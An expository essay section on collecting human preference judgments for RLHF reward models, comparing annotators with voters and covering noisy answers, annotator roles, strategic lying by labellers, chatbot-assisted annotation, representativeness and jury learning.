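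Noisy answers increase the number of questions needed. If annotators answer according to their real preferences 80% of the time, as the retest figures suggested, five questions on which two known groups disagree place a person in the right group 94% of the time, and seven do so 97% of the time. Asking that many is easy for a project with many annotators who each answer hundreds of questions, but impossible for one that collects a single vote from each user.

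The most expensive remedy is to ask many people to compare the same pair. Estimating a 60–40 split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 annotators. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per label, that is roughly $120 for one pair, compared with $18 for the 14 answers that establish broad agreement on B over C. Developers could reserve this for a sample of prompts on which they expect people to differ, and use the results to check whether the reward model's ranking matches the one their intended voting rule would produce.

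## How an annotator's position differs from a voter's

Elicitation methods in voting theory assume that a voter already has a ranking of the candidates, and that her answers count because the result affects her. An annotator paid to judge responses may have no such ranking, and the result may never affect her.

Dai and Fleisig set out the main differences between the two settings in 2024:

| | Election | Reward modelling |
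|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | A sample from an endless supply of prompts and responses |
| People | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every alternative | Evaluators who each compare a few alternatives and may not represent the population |
| Result | One or more winners | A function that scores any alternative, including new ones |
| Test of success | Axioms, or the welfare lost by the outcome | How well the scores carry over to new prompts and responses |

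In later work, Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable, and that the scores must generalize to a wider population as well as to new texts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why annotators' judgments should count at all.

### Whose judgment counts

A voter who prefers an unpopular candidate isn't mistaken, because she can vote as she likes, but an annotator who prefers a response that names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president is wrong.

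Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, and the developers can overrule them. In the evidence role, they help the developers find out a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, their choice settles the matter because of whom they represent, even if the developers disagree.

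InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers collected HH-RLHF, they instead let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classes as evidence.

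The right role depends on the question. The first two columns below follow Coyne's recommendations, and the last follows from the definitions of the roles:

| Question | Recommended role | Can an annotator be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps mixed with evidence | Yes, if the developers would choose differently |
| Is this advice about a drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Yes |
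| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's standards | Yes about the community, but not about her own reaction |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | No |

Voting theory contains a similar divide. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two ways to interpret a vote. In the first, voters want different things, and the vote finds a compromise that serves their combined interests. In the second, some candidates really are better, and each vote is noisy evidence about which. The election question fits the first interpretation. The drug question fits the second, and so does extension, with the developers' opinion as the correct answer. Offensiveness falls between the two, because the developers want to know a fact about how opinion divides.

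The Borda count makes sense on both readings. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it gives the best estimate of the correct winner if voters err independently and each place in a ranking is twice as likely to hold that winner as the place below. With three alternatives, a voter would put the correct winner first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Some rules, including Bucklin's, have no such justification. If two groups of votes each favour A as the most likely correct winner, the combined votes should too, but Conitzer and Sandholm find a group of three voters and a group of four that each elect A under Bucklin's rule, while all seven together elect B.

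When a questioner can stop depends on whether she treats answers as evidence or as votes. Suppose one of two responses is correct, annotators choose it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If neither response looks better in advance, then once one leads by three answers, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is correct. The questioner reaches that lead after about five answers on average, and she loses only a little evidence by skipping the remaining annotators. But if 101 voters are choosing according to their own interests, she can't be certain of the majority until 51 have chosen the same response.

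Quality control also depends on the annotator's role. Dropping annotators who often miss the correct answer improves the evidence, but when annotators have authority, dropping them because they disagree is more like striking voters off the roll. Coyne therefore advises against using agreement rates or the developers' own answers to validate the judgments of annotators with authority.

Annotators may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators were told to look for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne says this left it unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply her own meaning consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the difference. Using one annotator's answers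 to predict the other's then mixes answers to two different questions.

### Few responses for each annotator

If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors divided its 33,207 training prompts equally, with one contractor per prompt, each produced about 830 short rankings. Transitivity can't connect these rankings, because they have no responses in common. If a contractor prefers one recipe to another, and one political answer to another, we can't infer how she would rank either recipe against either political answer.

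An annotator therefore has no long personal ranking that the developers could leave unfinished to save questions. Transitivity can save only a few questions in each short list. Each prompt is also like an election with a single voter, so the developers can't save questions by choosing which voter to ask next.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats voters as a sample from an unknown distribution and examines how many are needed to choose an alternative with nearly the highest total welfare. For example, a random sample of about 90 people is enough to estimate a preference to within 10 percentage points, whether the population is a large town or a whole country. Sampling saves effort by leaving most people out rather than by shortening anyone's ranking.

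### Preferences formed during the questioning

Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence that people often form preferences while answering, instead of reporting ones they already had. People may choose A over B when comparing them directly, but give B the higher score when rating them. They also choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

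Voters can give inconsistent answers too. In a 1964 study, Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues had little relation to each other. But voters usually have much longer than annotators to form an opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 once and 54 another time. The reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. Another annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version at 0. The 100-point difference might come from misreading the scale, but smaller differences in ratings between prompts with the same meaning were also common. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

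If the question helps to form the preference, a format that takes less work may also change the ranking. A reply that seems balanced next to a rant may seem evasive next to a well-argued opinion. An annotator who splits eight responses into groups sees them all together, while one who judges pairs sees two at a time. In an adaptive method, her earlier answers also determine which responses she sees next. Minimax regret doesn't measure how the other responses she sees affect her answers, because it accounts only for the answers that are still missing.

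Developers could test whether the format affects annotators' judgments by having one group judge the same pairs twice and another judge them once as pairs and once through a split. Suppose the two judgments match 68% of the time in the first group, as in the retest of people's own ChatGPT queries, but only 60% of the time in the second. The format would probably account for the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, the developers would need around 560 independent comparisons in each group.

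They could also let annotators say they have no opinion, which a split into fixed halves doesn't allow. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers, according to research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite.

### Lying to change the result

Asking questions one at a time can give voters information that helps them lie. Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019), in *Lie on the Fly*, simulated Borda elections in which everyone learns after each answer which candidates can still win. Suppose a voter's true ranking is A, B, C, and A can no longer win. When the questioner asks her to compare A with B, she can pretend to prefer B. B then gets 2 points from her instead of 1, which helps it against C.

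A voter can't take back earlier answers, and the questioner would notice a contradiction, so each lie has to fit everything she has already said. The simulated voters lied whenever they found a lie that might help them and couldn't hurt them. On four sets of real rankings, with 7 to 11 candidates, lies made up only 0.3% to 0.5% of answers on average. When the questioner chose questions at random, the lies changed the winner in 9% to 16% of elections, depending on the dataset. Naamani-Dery and colleagues consider this a low impact, but it seems like a lot for so few lies.

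A questioner can reduce lying by asking only about pairs of candidates who can both still win, as long as such pairs remain, because voters in this model never have a safe reason to lie about them. Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that this precaution requires extra questions, although it reduced the number needed on three of the four datasets when the questioner chose questions at random.

Annotators may have less opportunity than voters to steer the result. Dai and Fleisig consider manipulation a less pressing concern when there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring function. They cite research on classifiers in which around 10% of people had to coordinate to have a substantial effect.

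In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who want the trained policy to serve their own preferences. With one existing method, a single labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which nobody can gain by lying, can do *k* times worse than the best policy in the worst case, because it has to follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed outcomes.

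The proposed remedy is only approximately strategyproof and needs further assumptions. It estimates each labeller's feature weights separately, then combines them using medians. If three people's weights on a feature are 1, 2 and 9, changing the 9 to 90 raises the average from 4 to 31 but leaves the median at 2. Halving the possible gain from lying takes about four times as many answers per labeller, and those answers have to cover all the features. Active learning would weaken this protection if each person answered only a few questions, concentrated where the reward model is uncertain.

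In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider workers who give feedback repeatedly and may exaggerate to gain influence, as some weather forecasters do with the chance of rain. Their method gives more weight to workers whose answers turn out to be accurate. They prove that workers then do best by answering truthfully, and that the platform's total loss over *T* rounds grows like √*T* instead of *T*.

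The method depends on learning the right answer later, for example from traffic sensors. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. An annotator's judgment about which of two condolence letters is kinder can't be checked this way either.

### Hurrying and using AI

Paid annotators can also gain by doing less work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, they will give random answers to save effort. Since a company can't observe effort directly, it has to base pay or bonuses on a sample of checked answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using check questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions.

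Splits may work well as check questions. Someone who answers at random gets a pair right half the time, but correctly splits eight responses into the better four and the worse four only once in 70 attempts. Six pairs would catch random answers about as reliably, but honest annotators would have to read twelve responses instead of eight. The split would need four clearly good responses and four clearly bad ones, or careful annotators would often fail it too.

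Annotators can also pass the work to a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Workers used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Over half of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as preferences or evaluations. Among the assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 were for tasks whose instructions banned AI, and all 60 were paid.

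Other estimates are much higher. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues may also have missed some cases, because they didn't see workers' use of other chatbots.

In the Prolific data, AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Ranking eight long responses is more like those tasks than comparing two short ones is, so a format that saves time for honest annotators may also give others more reason to use a chatbot. A chatbot's answers may also be very consistent, so a method that sends the hardest questions to the most consistent annotators could favour people who copy from a chatbot.

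### Whom the annotators represent

Voters in an election are normally the people the result affects, or at least those entitled to decide. Developers usually choose annotators for their availability, skill or agreement with the developers. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who played the part of users, while Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied these two datasets and a third, and found that people preferred responses that agreed with the user only for particular combinations of claims, users and instructions. Judgments from people in one position may therefore poorly predict what people in another would prefer.

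Asking more questions doesn't help if the annotators don't represent the users. Suppose 60% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer response A to response B. If 90% of annotators are younger, 57% of annotators will prefer A, but if users are evenly divided between the age groups, only 45% of users will. A questioner who stops once she is sure what most annotators prefer will choose A, even though most users prefer B.

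Reweighting helps if the developers know who is missing. But with 100 annotators, the correction relies on ten older people, and the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Recruiting 50 people from each group would reduce the margin to about 9 points with the same number of answers.

### Making annotation more like an election

Public-input projects can restore some features of an election. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a body chosen to represent the public picks a set of written principles, and a language model uses them to judge responses. Everyone can read a short list of principles, so each participant can have a complete ranking of them, as voting theory assumes. With 20 principles, finding one person's full ranking takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case, so a method that stops early could avoid many of these. Participants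 don't have to judge the responses themselves, but they don't control how the model interprets their principles.

Jury learning, which Coyne also discusses, keeps individual judgments separate. It models every annotator in the dataset, then lets the developer choose which groups make up the jury and in what proportions. In the example above, a jury with equal numbers of younger and older people would favour B. The method still needs enough answers from older people to model them well.

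Personal reward models let each user's answers affect only her own results. LoRe, a recent example, gives each user her own weights on a small set of shared reward functions. The user has authority over her own preferences and nobody to outvote, so she has little reason to lie. She can also answer questions over many conversations, which gives developers a long record of her answers.

A person's preferences may depend on how developers ask about them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before building personal models of them. Some decisions also have to apply to everyone. Dai and Fleisig contrast the best way to explain a maths problem, which can vary between users, with the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory, which may require a common policy. Developers would still need to decide whose judgments count towards that policy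 and how to combine them.
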